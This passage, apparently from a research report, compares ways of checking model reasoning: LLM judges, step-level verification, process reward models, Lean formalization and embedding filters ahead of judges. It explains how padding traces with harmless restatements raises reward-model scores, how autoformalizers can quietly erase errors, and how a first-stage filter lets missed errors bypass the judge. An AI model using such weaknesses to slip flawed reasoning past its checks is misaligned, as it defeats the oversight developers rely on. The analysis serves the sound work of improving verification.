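Evidence on errors in real research is still limited. In *SnapJudge* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rated the severity of problems in 17 proofs in which reviewers had found a flaw and 13 that reviewers had called correct. When a flawed proof was compared with a correct one, the flawed proof had the higher severity rating 81% of the time. With only 30 proofs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 96%.

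More careful reading can help. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, had a model justify every step in writing and list the facts it relied on. This method rejected all ten invalid proofs in the test, while a judge that read the whole proof at once rejected eight. But it also failed to verify three of the 11 valid proofs, because they relied on conventions that the model didn't know.

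**Process reward models** score each step, usually after training on labelled steps, and need little enough compute to be used throughout training. They can beat a general judge built on the same model. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that, at finding the first wrong step, the reward model scored 58.3 and the judge 49.8 on the easiest of four datasets, and 39.8 and 26.6 on the hardest.

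Their scores respond to things other than correctness. If a trace's score is the average $\bar r$ of its k step scores, adding m restatements with an average score of $\bar r_{\text{new}}$ changes it by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{new}} - \bar r).$$

If a four-step trace with one bad step averages 0.7, adding four harmless restatements that score 0.9 each raises the average to 0.8 without fixing the bad step. Shihab and colleagues found that adding such steps raised the score by more than a tenth for 48% of traces with one widely used model. Using the lowest step score instead of the average would prevent this, but a single false alarm would then cause a sound trace to be rejected.

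**Formal proof checkers.** Lean is a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. A proof that Lean accepts establishes the statement as written in Lean, but the translation from ordinary language may be wrong. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) changed one number or symbol in a written proof (in one illustration, "2x = 14" becomes "2x = 16") and had seven models translate it into Lean. Five of the models kept the change in an average of only 6% of the translations that could be classified, and restored the original in the rest. The best model kept the change 42% of the time.

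A translator could turn "18 − 60 = 42" back into "60 − 18 = 42" in the same way, and Lean would then accept it. According to *LeanSide* (2026), some systems check whether a translation is faithful by measuring its semantic similarity to the original. If they use embeddings to measure that similarity, the check has the same weakness as embedding-based oversight.

Translating each step to check it also has limits. Some steps can't be translated, and *Safe* (2025), a system that works this way, records them as a separate outcome. An audit should count these steps separately, because treating them as passed would hide misses. The work of translation also grows in proportion to the number of statements, as *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* (2026) points out.

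A model can avoid translation by writing its reasoning in a checkable form from the start. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) had models prove facts about pairs of small programs in a formal system. The checker accepted 94% of GPT-6.1 Sol's proofs and 54.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's, although both models predicted the programs' outputs correctly on at least 93% of the pairs. Formal checking makes a false step much harder to hide, but it works only where a formal language fits the task, and a rejected proof may still have a correct conclusion.

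### Embeddings as a first filter

Since judges cost more than embeddings, developers may want to embed every trace and send only the suspicious ones to a judge. At the prices above, judging all 100,000 traces would cost about $3,300 with the cheapest group of models and $39,600 with Opus 4.6. Judging only the 15,700 traces that the embedding monitor flags would cost about $500 and $6,200, respectively. Long reasoning traces would cost more to judge than these short solutions, so the savings could be larger in practice.

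But the judge never sees the 1,000 broken traces that the filter missed. If the filter catches a share $R_1$ of the broken traces and the judge catches a share $R_2$ of those it receives, the two together catch

$$R = R_1 R_2,$$

which can't exceed $R_1$. With an $R_1$ of 0.5 and an $R_2$ of 0.9, they catch 45%. A perfect judge would raise this only to 50%. Developers who test the judge on the traces it receives will see that it catches 90% of the errors, and may not realise that more than half get through.

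A looser filter misses fewer broken traces but saves the judge less work. To flag 95% of the broken traces at an AUROC of 0.77, the filter would have to send the judge 73,000 traces, which saves only 27% of the work. To flag 95% of the broken traces but only 15% of the sound ones, it would need an AUROC of about 0.97. None of the results for small edits at matched overlap comes close to that.

Embeddings make more sense as a first filter when the error changes the topic, as in Sinha's test with swapped answers, or when a slower model reranks the search results. For small errors, the score is safer for deciding which traces to review first than for deciding which to skip. Developers could send the highest-risk traces to the judge first and reserve part of the budget for a random sample of the rest, so that traces scored as low-risk still have some chance of being reviewed.
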